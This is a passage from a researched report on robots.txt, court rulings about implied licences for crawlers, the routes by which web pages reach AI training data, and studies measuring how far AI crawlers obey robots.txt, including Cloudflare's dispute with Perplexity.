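Gordon Roy Parker, an author who represented himself, sued Yahoo and Microsoft for showing cached copies of works he offered for free on his website. Unlike Field, he does not seem to have published the works in order to sue, but he admitted in his complaint that both companies offered ways to opt out and that he had not used them.

In *Parker v. Yahoo!, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania found an implied licence on the basis of that complaint alone. The search engines could infer from Parker's silence that he knew of the cached copies and approved of them. The result did not change because he had registered his works and put a copyright notice on his site. The court also said that Field's motives had not affected the licence in the earlier case, because the test is how the owner's conduct looks to the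 other party.

This ruling extended *Field* to an owner with a sincere complaint, but it still relied on what he knew. Yahoo had asked the court to accept several web pages, including one about robots.txt, as evidence of how opting out worked. The court declined and used Parker's admissions instead. An owner who denied knowing about the opt-outs would have been harder to defeat at such an early stage.

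The ruling also set a limit on permission by silence. The search engines had given Parker nothing in return for the licence, and US courts have allowed owners to revoke such licences. Some have treated a lawsuit as a revocation. Parker said that both companies kept showing his pages after he sued them. The court refused to dismiss that part of his claim because continuing over his objection "might constitute direct infringement". An owner who has never posted a robots.txt file may therefore be able to withdraw permission in another way. The court left the question open because neither company had addressed it.

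Parker could not challenge the search engines' first copy of his pages. He had already lost a case against Google, and the court read that decision as accepting that a search engine may copy a page to index it.

Goldman, in a comment on the decision quoted in Schwimmer Legal's *Prof Goldman* (2008), notes that the search engines had apparently taken their copies from Parker's own site and not from someone else's unauthorised copy. This matters because only the person who runs a site can add a tag or a robots.txt file to it, so it makes little sense to infer a writer's permission from the settings of a website the writer doesn't control.

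### Associated Press v. Meltwater: silence is not permission

The Associated Press (AP) is a news agency that licenses its articles to about 8,000 customers, many of which publish them on open websites. Meltwater was a monitoring service whose clients paid thousands of dollars a year to learn when their company or another chosen subject appeared in the news. Its crawlers scanned about 162,000 news sites daily. For each match, the client usually received the headline with a link, up to 300 characters from the start of the article, and a shorter extract around the search term.

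AP sued Meltwater over 33 articles, which Meltwater had collected from roughly 1,200 websites. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2013), the law firm that represented AP, Meltwater argued that it had a licence from AP to copy and resell AP's content because AP had neither used robots.txt to block it nor required AP's members and customers to do so.

In *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc* (2013), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York rejected the argument, partly because robots.txt can convey so little. A site owner can use the file to tell a crawler to stay away, but Meltwater had offered no evidence that the owner could also use it to specify which uses were allowed or how much a visitor could copy. Welcoming search engines does not mean agreeing to everything that any crawler might do with the site's pages.

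Using robots.txt to express AP's permissions would also have been impractical. AP licensed some companies, including Meltwater's competitors, to crawl its articles. Every time it gained or lost one of these customers, each website that published AP articles would have had to change its robots.txt file. The alternative was to list every unwelcome crawler on the web, and the court doubted that any site could keep such a list accurate. Meltwater had also reserved the right to ignore a file that named it.

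The court also objected on policy grounds. Most people want search engines to visit as many sites as possible. If leaving a site open counted as permission to copy it, owners worried about copying would have to turn crawlers away, and search engines would have fewer pages to show.

Meltwater cited *Field* and *Parker*, but the court found them of little help. The site owners in those cases knew that the search engines would honour a specific tag and remove cached copies on request. Meltwater had no comparable tag and had not offered to remove articles. Its estoppel defence failed for similar reasons. Many of the websites it crawled had terms of use that prohibited commercial copying, and AP had sued one of Meltwater's competitors for similar conduct in 2007. AP did not have to use robots.txt, a paywall or a registration page before enforcing its copyright.

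Meltwater also claimed fair use, arguing that it was a kind of search engine. The court assumed that search engines transform what they copy, but found that Meltwater's service was different. Its subscribers clicked through to the articles about 0.08% of the time. One employee had recommended telling customers that an extract "saves you time so you don't have to read the full article".

Techdirt's *Sorry Fair Use, Court Says News Clipping Service Infringes On AP Copyrights* objected that the same reasoning could be used against an ordinary search engine, and that the decision on robots.txt increased this risk. The court had partly answered this by saying that a crawler whose copying is fair use does not need a licence. But Techdirt was right that the decision removed some of a search engine's protection, because courts decide fair use case by case, whereas an implied licence would have covered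 any site that had not opted out.

### Germany and Belgium disagree about consent

European courts faced the same question without a general fair use doctrine, so the owner's consent mattered more. In 2010 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on a claim by an artist who had put pictures of her work on her website. Google's image search displayed thumbnails of them.

The German court held that the artist had not given Google a licence, because nothing she did showed an intention to transfer any rights. But it found that she had consented in a weaker sense, which was enough to make the thumbnails lawful. It reasoned that anyone who puts pictures on the open web without using the available means of keeping them out of image search must expect the uses that are customary there. The court thought it reasonable to put this burden on the owner, since a search engine cannot check the rights to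 every picture it finds. The artist could withdraw her consent, but only by excluding the pictures, because objecting to Google while leaving them open contradicted her own conduct.

On this point the German ruling is less favorable to owners than *Parker*, in which a lawsuit might have ended the permission. The German ruling also covers only customary uses, which leaves open how a use becomes customary and who decides.

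In the Belgian case, the newspapers won a first court ruling against Google in September 2006. Copiepresse, which manages copyright for French- and German-language newspapers, had sued over the headlines and extracts in Google News. It also objected to cached links, which still let people read articles that the papers had moved into paid archives. Google replied that the papers could have prevented both uses with robots.txt or a tag.

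The Brussels courts rejected that defence in 2007 and again on appeal in 2011. They reasoned that copyright requires permission in advance and is not merely a right to object, so an owner does not give permission by failing to post an exclusion.

The facts explain some of the disagreement. Thumbnails helped people find the artist's site, while the cached articles competed with something the newspapers were selling. But the courts also applied different rules, since German law expected the owner to exclude the search engine, while Belgian law required the search engine to ask permission first.

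The newspapers still depended on Google after they won in court. In July 2011 Google removed them from its ordinary search results as well, saying that the court order required it. The papers complained, and Google restored them within days, after they made clear that they did not object to appearing there.

### Which rulings depended on how search works?

Courts that ruled for search engines relied on specific things the search engines did, while most rulings against crawlers did not depend on such facts.

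| Case | Had the site posted a refusal? | Who won? | Features of search that supported the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| eBay v. Bidder's Edge | Yes | The site | None |
| Healthcare Advocates v. Harding | Yes | The visitor | None |
| Field v. Google | No | The search engine | A known opt-out, removal on request, links to the original |
| Parker v. Yahoo | No | The search engines, for the most part | A known opt-out, removal on request |
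| AP v. Meltwater | No | The publisher | None, and Meltwater lost partly because it lacked them |
| German image-search case | No | The search engine | Customary thumbnails, an available opt-out |
| Copiepresse v. Google | No | The publishers | None |

*Field* is the clearest example. If Google had used its stored pages for a purpose site owners had not heard of, or had offered no way to refuse that purpose without leaving the search results, Field could not have consciously chosen to allow the use, and the court would have had no basis for inferring a licence. The estoppel defence would also have failed, because it required him to know what Google was doing. The German court's reasoning would be hard to apply too, since a use few people know about is hardly customary.

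*Meltwater* and *Copiepresse* rest on the ordinary rule that a copier needs either permission or a legal exception. That rule applies to any crawler, whatever its purpose. *eBay* would also apply to any crawler that puts enough load on a server.

These cases give less guidance on crawlers that copy a page despite a posted refusal. Suppose ExampleBot fetches /archive/1998.html from the small newspaper whose robots.txt file disallows that page. ExampleBot's operator could hardly claim an implied licence, because the newspaper had refused permission. But to hold the operator liable, the newspaper must still show that the copying infringed its copyright, and in the United States the operator can still argue fair use.

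The effect of the newspaper's refusal therefore depends on which court's reasoning applies. Under *Field*, it could deprive the operator of a complete defence. Under *Meltwater*, the operator probably had no licence anyway, so the case would depend on fair use with or without a robots.txt file. Ignoring the refusal might still be evidence of bad faith, since the *Field* court gave Google credit for honouring such requests, but none of the seven courts had to decide whether ignoring them should count against a crawler's operator.

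## How does collecting training data differ from crawling for search?

A search engine normally uses its own crawler to fetch a page from the site that published it, and keeps returning for newer versions. The company that uses the copy is therefore the same one that read the site's robots.txt. In AI training, one organisation often copies a page and another uses it, sometimes years later.

### How a page reaches a training set

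The simplest way for a developer to collect training data is with its own crawler, such as GPTBot or ClaudeBot. The crawler reads the site's robots.txt, and if it obeys a rule blocking a page, the developer doesn't get the page through that crawler. For the site's owner, this is similar to search crawling.

AI developers also get training data through intermediaries, of which Common Crawl is probably the most important. This non-profit has used its crawler, CCBot, to build a free public archive of the web since 2007. Search Engine Journal reports that filtered Common Crawl pages made up roughly 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Mozilla reviewed language models released between 2019 and 2023 and found that 64% had used the archive in some form.

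Developers usually filter the archive before training on it, to remove racist text, profanity and bad prose. PPC Land counts more than 50 training datasets made from the archive, including Google's C4. CCBot checks robots.txt when it visits a site, but people who later filter the archive or train a model on the result work from stored files and don't need to contact the site.

Developers can also buy pages. According to Law360's *News Orgs Say Brave Is 'Dealer' For Scraped Content*, The New York Times and a group of regional newspapers accuse Brave Software, which makes a browser and a search engine, of scraping news articles and selling them to leading AI companies as training data. *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reported the lawsuit on 2 November, and the claims are still allegations. In such a sale, only the seller's crawler could have read the site's robots.txt,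 so the buyer has to trust the seller about what the file allowed.

Some datasets contain only links. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court’s Ruling on LAION* explains that LAION, a German non-profit, published a huge list of links to images. Anyone who wants to train on those images has to download them first and could check each site's current robots.txt while doing so, but nothing about the list requires this.

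A crawler can also find a copy of a page's text on somebody else's website, where it reads that site's robots.txt, not the original site's. The Associated Press faced this problem in *Meltwater*. In a paper for a workshop on AI opt-outs, OpenAI (2024) called robots.txt "an incomplete solution" because creators often don't control the sites where their work appears. The company said it was developing Media Manager, a tool that would recognise works by their content, and hoped to have it ready by 2025. OpenAI's crawler documentation in 2026 still offered owners only robots.txt.

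The last route to training data is to reuse pages crawled for search. Cloudflare, a network company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, notes in *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025) that Google and Microsoft use the same crawlers for search and AI training, unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A page that Googlebot copied for Google Search can therefore also help train Gemini, unless the site disallows Google-Extended.

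| Route | Whose robots.txt matters? | Who reads it? | When? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own crawler | The origin site's | The developer | When it crawls |
| Common Crawl | The origin site's | CCBot | When it crawls, perhaps years before training |
| Bought or shared dataset | The origin site's | The seller or compiler, if anyone | When it collects the pages |
| Copy on another site | The other site's | Any crawler that finds the copy | When it crawls |
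| Page fetched for search | The origin site's | The search company | When it crawls, and again if it checks a training token |

### What the developers' controls cover

OpenAI published no way for a site to stay out of its training data until it introduced GPTBot on August 7, 2023. The company said it would filter out pages behind paywalls and sources known to gather personal information. PPC Land (2026) reports that Canada's privacy commissioner later pointed out that OpenAI had collected most of the data for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 before it introduced GPTBot.

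Google followed in September with a new token, Google-Extended. In the announcement quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google-Extended Is The New Google Crawler To Block Bard Or Google AI*, Google presented the token as a way for sites to choose whether to "help improve" its chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, and its AI services for developers. The announcement was vague about what "improve" included, but Google has since specified training and grounding.

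Anthropic expanded its documentation in February 2026 to explain what each of its three bots does and what happens if a site blocks it, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Anthropic Updates Crawler Docs* (2026). Site owners can also slow Anthropic's crawlers with a nonstandard Crawl-delay line in robots.txt. Anthropic promises not to bypass CAPTCHAs, the puzzles sites use to keep bots out.

OpenAI's December 2025 revision exempted ChatGPT-User from robots.txt because a user starts each fetch. It also made the training control clearer by removing the mention of training from the description of OAI-SearchBot, which left GPTBot as the token for that purpose. According to PPC Land, ChatGPT-User now also handles requests from custom versions of ChatGPT and from outside applications connected to it. A person using such an application might start a long series of fetches, and comparing ChatGPT-User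 to an ordinary browser is less convincing in that case than for a single fetch.

User-triggered fetches are still a small part of AI crawling. SEOmator's *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026), which draws on Cloudflare's public data, puts them at 3.9% of requests from AI bots in October, up from 2.2% in January. Training accounted for 43.8% and mixed-purpose crawlers for 39.2%.

OpenAI has also said it will support the shared training opt-out announced in October 2026, but Search Engine World (2026) advises site owners to keep using the GPTBot rule until it does.

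### Visitors in return for pages

Search engines gave most site owners a reason to welcome their crawlers by sending visitors back. Cloudflare measures this exchange with a crawl-to-refer ratio. *The crawl before the fall… of referrals* (Belson and Rhea) defines the ratio as the number of web pages a company's bots request divided by the number of page visits that arrive from that company's sites. Cloudflare identifies those visits by the Referer header, in which a browser gives the address of the page that contained the link. A ratio of 100 means that the company requested 100 pages for each visit it sent.

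The 2025 figures below come from Cloudflare's own report, and the 2026 figures from SEOmator.

| Pages crawled per visit | January 2025 | July 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 286,930 | 38,066 | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,217 | 1,091 | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 55 | 195 | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

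Anthropic's ratio fell by 99% in the first ten months of 2026. Cloudflare had linked an earlier fall to Claude's web search, which launched in March 2025 and links to its sources. The ratio rose for Perplexity, an AI search company, because its crawling grew much faster than the traffic it sent.

The ratios probably make AI companies look worse than they are. Belson and Rhea say that visits from Claude's app carry no Referer header, and they believe the same is true of other apps, so Cloudflare misses those visits. A similar problem distorts OpenAI's figure for October. SEOmator can also recognise visits from ChatGPT to its own site by a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links. The header appeared on 149 of 274 such visits in the week of 13 September and on 3 of 601 in the week of 18 October, so ChatGPT was sending this site more visitors while Cloudflare's data showed a collapse.

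Small ratios also need careful interpretation. Cloudflare lowered every 2026 figure by exactly one between late October and mid-November, which cut Google's by about a fifth but made no real difference to Anthropic's.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that Cloudflare adds all of a company's bots together. A training crawler sends no visitors to a site, because the pages it copies go into a model rather than a list of links. PPC Land mentions the objection that it is unfair to judge such a crawler by referrals, since it was never meant to produce them. That is a fair criticism of the ratio as a score, but the lack of referrals is still a problem for the site's owner. The visitors come from chatbots that search the web, and an owner can get those visitors without allowing training.

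Many site owners treat training and search crawlers differently. Cloudflare examined 4,367 robots.txt files from leading sites on 26 October 2026. SEOmator reports that 639 of them disallowed GPTBot from at least part of the site, while 363 explicitly allowed it. More files allowed OAI-SearchBot (332) than disallowed it (292).

AI companies reply that their products do send people to websites, and Google has said it remains committed to doing so, according to Dataconomy (2025). Anthropic's falling ratio supports their claim, but AI products still send far fewer people to websites than search does. In October, Google accounted for 91% of the referrals Cloudflare counted, Claude for 0.4% and ChatGPT for 0.17%, though the missing headers lower ChatGPT's figure.

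Publishers who block AI crawlers may also lose more traffic than the direct clicks they give up. According to PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton estimated that these publishers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. An earlier version of the study estimated that large publishers lost 23% of monthly visits, so the estimate is not very stable. The researchers attributed most of the loss to the publishers' brands appearing less often in AI answers. The result supports allowing AI search crawlers more strongly than it supports allowing training, because PPC Land reports it for AI crawlers in general.

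The separation affects developers differently. If a company ignores training refusals, site owners could block its search crawler too, so OpenAI and Anthropic have something to lose. A company that only sells datasets doesn't face that risk. In SEOmator's view, Meta doesn't either, since it has no product that sends visitors back to sites, although its AI crawler is among the busiest on the web.

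### Seeing what happened to a page

An owner can check whether a search engine lists a forbidden page by searching for it, as Luu did with the Bell Labs site. Owners can't check most training sets this way, because developers rarely publish them. The owner's server log may show that GPTBot fetched a page, but it can't show whether the page survived filtering or which models OpenAI trained on it. If a chatbot repeats a passage from the page, that only suggests the page was used in training, since the text may have come from a copy elsewhere.

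Even the log can be hard to interpret. Anthropic publishes the network addresses its bots use, but PPC Land points out that the list doesn't show which bot uses which address. An owner can confirm that a visitor came from Anthropic, but must rely on how the bot identifies itself to tell whether it was collecting for search or training. Common Crawl's *CCBot* warns that other crawlers falsely use CCBot's name, and explains how to check a visitor's address.

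Common Crawl is more open than most developers because anyone can look up a site in its index. But a result of "no captures" doesn't show that the archive holds no copy. Common Crawl's executive director wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that the index is a search tool and was never meant to confirm removals (Skrenta, 2025).

### Knowing who collects and who uses

Koster's register of robots could cover most of the operators that mattered. The large AI crawlers are also easy to name, but the list changes quickly. By October 2026, ShapBot, which Parallel Web Systems uses to supply web pages to other firms' software, made up 4.6% of all crawler traffic on Cloudflare's network, more than Amazon's crawler. Cloudflare's directory of bots did not include it. Another 18.7% of crawler traffic was unclassified, up from 13.5% in July.

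Owners who disallow crawlers by name have trouble keeping up with the names. In the October scan, 356 files still disallowed "anthropic-ai", an older Anthropic name, and 567 disallowed ClaudeBot. A ban in the asterisk group would cover the crawlers they miss, but it would also cover small search engines and archives they might welcome.

Even a complete list of crawlers would leave out everyone who downloads an archive of crawled pages. Stefan Baack, formerly a researcher at Mozilla, suggested that Common Crawl require users to credit it, which would help publishers trace their work. Skrenta declined, telling The Atlantic, "We can't police that whole thing."

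In September 2025, Common Crawl began to pass on some refusals by publishing a registry of the sites whose owners had sent it legal opt-out requests. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many of its users were "not aware of the legal notices we have received". The registry covers the BBC, the Financial Times and, through one trade association's entry, more than 900 news sites. Developers can use it to leave those sites out, but Common Crawl does not require anyone to consult it. News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content* asks for more, including terms of use that prohibit all AI uses of the archive.

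### Copies that outlast a refusal

A search engine can drop a page from its results if it returns and finds a new Disallow rule. Training data is harder to correct. Suppose the small newspaper's robots.txt once allowed every crawler.

- **March 2022.** CCBot reads the file, fetches /archive/1998.html and stores it in that month's archive.
- **Late 2022.** A research group filters the archive into a training dataset and publishes it. The group has no reason to look at the newspaper's robots.txt.
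- **September 2023.** The newspaper disallows CCBot and GPTBot. Within about a day both stop fetching its pages, and later archives leave them out. The 2022 copies stay where they are.
- **2025.** The newspaper asks Common Crawl to remove the page. Common Crawl adds the newspaper to its registry and hides the page from its index, but does not edit the 2022 archive.
- **2026.** A developer downloads the research group's dataset and trains a new model on it.

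Nobody in this example disobeyed robots.txt. The only crawler that took the page had permission at the time, and the developer that used the page in 2026 never sent a crawler to the site. To refuse in time, the newspaper would have had to disallow CCBot before March 2022, more than a year before OpenAI gave sites a way to disallow GPTBot.

The fourth step follows Common Crawl's stated practice. Skrenta says the organisation can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking them, so it filters the pages out of later crawls and its public search tools. The New York Times asked for its articles to be removed in July 2023, and in November a spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied. Two years later The Atlantic found many of them still in the archive, in files whose contents showed no changes since 2016. Common Crawl had told other publishers that removal was 50%, 70% or 80% complete,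 and when The Atlantic asked about those figures, Skrenta didn't explain them. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that a publishers' trade body has since threatened legal action over such statements. Skrenta denies misleading anyone and says Common Crawl never described the work as complete.

The result might differ if the developer had collected the page with its own crawler, depending on what its opt-out covers. Anthropic describes a block on ClaudeBot as a signal about a site's future material, so the block would not cover a copy made in 2022. Google's wording refers to the training of future models, which could cover a page that Googlebot copied before the owner opted out. OpenAI says that disallowing GPTBot indicates that a site's content "should not be used" in training, but doesn't distinguish old copies from new ones. Site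 owners cannot check how any of the three companies treats pages it already holds.

Spawning argues that developers should check for refusals again when they train, and it makes tools for doing so. In the example, the developer would look up the newspaper's rules in 2026, find the refusal and drop the page. This seems practical for datasets that record where each page came from. It would not catch copies on other sites, and it would share the Internet Archive's problem with expired domains, where a new owner's robots.txt also governs the old owner's pages. It also would not affect models that are already trained.

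Developers and Common Crawl answer that they honour refusals once sites make them, and there is some evidence that this has an effect. The BBC disallows CCBot in its robots.txt, and Search Engine Journal found three records from bbc.com among the 2.14 billion pages in Common Crawl's archive for July 2026. This example doesn't show how consistently AI crawlers honour refusals.

Disallowing a training crawler helps most when a site keeps publishing. A newspaper that disallowed GPTBot in 2023 has kept three years of reporting away from that crawler. Developers evidently want new pages, since their crawlers keep coming back. The same rule helps a photographer much less if their portfolio has hardly changed since 2022, because a crawler may have copied nearly all of it before the rule existed.

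## Do AI crawlers obey robots.txt in practice?

In the best controlled studies, the training crawlers that OpenAI and Anthropic run under their own names obeyed a complete ban. User-triggered fetchers comply much less often, and the measurements capture very few crawlers that hide their identity. Headline figures often combine these programs, and many come from companies with something to sell to site owners.

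### How many sites refuse AI crawlers?

The share of sites that refuse AI crawlers depends mainly on which sites a researcher counts. The usual baseline is *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues' audit of 14,000 websites that supply common training datasets. It found that restrictions on AI crawlers rose rapidly in 2023 and 2024, and that OpenAI's crawlers faced more restrictions than other developers' did. Liu and colleagues later estimated that the audit's software misread about 10% of robots.txt files, an error Longpre's team has since corrected.

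Four counts from 2026 cover very different sites. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index (Nov 25, 2026)* retrieved robots.txt from 6,368 of the 10,000 most popular sites in the Tranco ranking. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* reports a Cloudflare scan of 4,261 files. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, covers about 500 news publishers. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, by Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, sampled young software and finance companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator and got usable responses from 569.

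| Sites | Date in 2026 | Refuse a training crawler | Refuse an AI search crawler |
|---|---|---|---|
| News publishers (IPTC) | Not given | 38.1% (GPTBot) | 20.0% (OAI-SearchBot) |
| Popular sites (AnswerIndex) | 25 November | 16.8% (GPTBot) | 6.7% (OAI-SearchBot) |
| Cloudflare's scan (SEOmator) | 5 October | 12.8% (GPTBot) | 6.5% (OAI-SearchBot) |
| Start-ups (Mehri and colleagues) | 7 October | 3.2% (any of seven) | 0.5% (any of three) |

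In every sample, more sites refuse training crawlers than search crawlers, as one would expect if owners care about the visitors they get in return. User-triggered fetchers fall in between, with 24.8% of the news publishers refusing ChatGPT-User and 0.9% of the start-ups refusing at least one such fetcher. Only 1.2% of the news publishers refuse Microsoft's search crawler, bingbot.

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites refusing at least one AI crawler in robots.txt rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025. Among misinformation sites, the share was 9.1%. A developer whose crawler obeys robots.txt therefore loses access to a far larger share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

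Counts differ partly because researchers define a refusal differently. Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reported in September 2026 that nearly four in ten top sites were closed to AI crawlers that obey robots.txt, more than twice AnswerIndex's share for GPTBot. The number of sites that refuse at least one crawler is always at least as high as the number that refuse a particular one. In the IPTC's sample, about half of the publishers refuse at least one.

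AnswerIndex corrected its figures four days after publishing them. Its software had counted 715 sites that returned a 401 or 403 error for robots.txt as refusing every crawler, although under RFC 9309 such an error leaves a crawler free to fetch anything. The correction cut the figure for GPTBot from 25.2% to 16.8% and for OAI-SearchBot from 16.2% to 6.7%. Some of those sites may well block AI crawlers on the server, but they haven't refused them in robots.txt.

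Most site owners still disallow AI crawlers by name. Deck (2026), in the Nieman Lab article *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reported that Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, Barron's and MarketWatch, switched in May 2026 to disallowing all bots by default and listing the exceptions. The Journal's robots.txt file allows more than 60 bots, including search crawlers and three bots from OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth over $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. About 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites now disallow bots by default, including Reuters and The Register. A default ban covers crawlers the owner has never heard of, which matters because Known Agents, a bot-analytics company, tracks more than 2,000 AI-related bots.

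The Journal's exceptions also show that publishers can block crawlers as a bargaining position. Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024, and that many of these sites belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

Other owners would like to refuse but don't know how. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, of whom 59% had never heard of robots.txt and more than 97% wanted some way to keep AI crawlers out. Most of the 1,182 artists' websites they examined ran on hosting services that don't let users edit the file. Squarespace offers a simple switch that adds bans on AI crawlers to the file, but only 17% of the 293 artists who used Squarespace had turned it on. The lack of a ban is therefore poor evidence of an artist's consent, at least under the reasoning in *Field*, which relied on what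 the owner knew.

### Training crawlers

Liu and colleagues built two small websites to test which AI crawlers obey robots.txt. One site's file disallowed every crawler through the asterisk group, and the other's disallowed AI crawlers by name. They linked to both sites from pages they controlled and recorded all visits from September 2024 to March 2025. Of the five training crawlers that visited, those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed the file. The fifth, Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and fetched pages anyway.

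The researchers checked the visitors' network addresses, so impostors probably didn't affect the result. But the sites held only basic text and images, so a developer gives up very little by not crawling them. It would give up more by obeying the robots.txt of a newspaper with a large archive.

For *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Duke University researchers experimented on a much busier site. In early 2025 they gave one university website four robots.txt files in turn, each for two weeks. They first left almost everything open, then asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between requests, then allowed only a folder called /page-data/, and finally disallowed the whole site. At the university's request, the last two files exempted eight crawlers, mostly those of search engines.

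The researchers scored each crawler under each rule. For the delay, the score is the share of gaps between requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the folder rule and the complete ban, it is the share of requests that went to a permitted address. Requests for robots.txt itself always count as permitted.

| Crawler | Purpose | 30-second delay | One folder only | Complete ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
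| GPTBot | Training | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Training | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | Training | 40% | 0% | 3% |
| Amazonbot | AI search | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | AI search | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | AI search | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| ChatGPT-User | User-triggered | 91% | 13% | 100% |

Across all types of bot, the average score fell from 62% for the delay to 31% for the folder rule and 26% for the complete ban. The researchers concluded that bots comply less with stricter rules, but GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored higher under the complete ban than under the delay. The delay was also an easy test for many bots, which already waited 30 seconds between requests even without the rule.

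The averages also give more weight to bots that make more requests, so a crawler that obeys a ban and mostly stays away counts for less than one that ignores it and takes hundreds of pages. Training crawlers as a group scored 77% under the complete ban, but that average does not describe how GPTBot, ClaudeBot or Bytespider behaved individually.

GPTBot's 31% under the folder rule is harder to explain, because it obeyed the complete ban soon afterwards. It may have kept using the earlier robots.txt file, which allowed access, for part of the two weeks. Either way, robots.txt may not reliably work for owners who want to close most of a site but leave one section open.

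### Search crawlers

Amazonbot, Applebot and OpenAI's search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, visited Liu and colleagues' test sites and obeyed both robots.txt files. But Applebot scored only 4% under Duke's complete ban.

The difference probably comes from Apple's policy that Applebot follows the rules for Googlebot when a robots.txt file doesn't name Applebot. Duke's file allowed Googlebot, but the policy gave Applebot no such permission on Liu and colleagues' sites, where one file named Applebot and the other had no separate group for Googlebot. Applebot seems to have followed Apple's announced policy but broken RFC 9309, under which it should have followed the asterisk group in Duke's file and stayed out.

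That explanation does not apply to PerplexityBot. Its figure under the complete ban, 20%, was not significantly different from its figure when almost the whole site was open.

In the Duke experiment, conventional search engines as a group scored a surprisingly low 19% under the complete ban. But the five search-engine crawlers with individual scores in the paper all scored at least 36%, so other crawlers must have pulled the average down. If those included crawlers exempt from the ban, such as Googlebot and bingbot, the group score counts permitted visits as breaches. The group score is therefore weak evidence that search engines have stopped obeying robots.txt.

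### User-triggered fetchers

In November 2024 Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's AI assistant to open pages on the test sites. Both read robots.txt and obeyed it. The researchers also identified 23 crawlers behind apps that outside developers had added to ChatGPT's store. Only one of these fetched the file correctly and obeyed it. Another requested it incorrectly because of a bug, one usually skipped it, and 20 never requested it.

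Later figures for ChatGPT's own fetcher, ChatGPT-User, come mainly from TollBit, a company that helps publishers charge AI bots for access. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* reports TollBit's finding that ChatGPT-User ignored robots.txt up to 42% of the time in late 2025, compared with an average of about 30% for AI bots. Many of those visits probably happened before OpenAI exempted ChatGPT-User from robots.txt that December.

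According to TollBit's 2026 figures for Europe, reported by PPC Land, about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached addresses that sites had disallowed. A few programs accounted for most of this. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and the search company You.com's YouBot each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the sites that had named them in robots.txt. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*, attributes ChatGPT-User's visits to OpenAI's exemption.

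These visits matter to owners who wanted to keep their pages out of chatbot answers, but they don't show that OpenAI collected the pages for training. TollBit's categories are also confusing because they list Bytespider as a page fetcher, while both 2025 studies class it as a training crawler.

### Cloudflare's accusation against Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of crawling under a false identity. Some of Cloudflare's customers had disallowed Perplexity's crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them on the server, but said Perplexity could still reach their pages. To test this, Cloudflare registered new domains that no search engine had listed, disallowed all crawlers and asked Perplexity questions about the sites. The answers described what was on the pages.

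Cloudflare said that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests came from a program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. These requests used network addresses outside Perplexity's published list, and Cloudflare estimated that there were three to six million of them a day. When Cloudflare ran the same kind of test on ChatGPT, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped crawling.

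Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had blamed it for traffic from BrowserBase, a company that runs automated browsers for many customers. Perplexity said it used BrowserBase for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that its software was not crawling, because it fetched pages to answer a user's question and did not store them for training. A spokesperson dismissed Cloudflare's post as a sales pitch.

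Perplexity's argument about users could explain why it answered questions about the test domains, since Cloudflare's staff had asked them. It would not excuse Perplexity if it posed as an ordinary browser to get around a server block. The claimed volume of traffic is the weakest part of the accusation because it depends on Cloudflare having identified the sender correctly. Deck reports the hidden crawling as fact. Even if Cloudflare was right about everything, its test covered pages fetched to answer users' questions and provides no evidence about training.

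### Why the published figures disagree

Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, reports that bots follow robots.txt 98.5% of the time. TollBit found that AI bots ignored the file about 30% of the time. Both figures can be accurate because Known Agents counts bots of all kinds. Conventional search crawlers and search-marketing companies' crawlers make up more than 40% of the bot traffic it measures, while AI assistants make up 3.8%. If those assistants ignored robots.txt 42% of the time and every other bot always obeyed it, overall compliance would still be 98.4%.

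The overall bypass rate can also rise because the mix of bots changes. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* reported that 13.26% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure of 3.3%. The previous quarter's edition reported that bots that retrieve pages for chatbot answers had overtaken training bots. If training crawlers ignored the file 2% of the time and retrieval bots 40%, an increase in retrieval bots from 10% of requests to 50% would raise the combined rate from about 6% to 21%, even if no bot behaved any worse. More sites were also refusing AI bots, so a bot that never read robots.txt would have broken more rules without changing its behavior.

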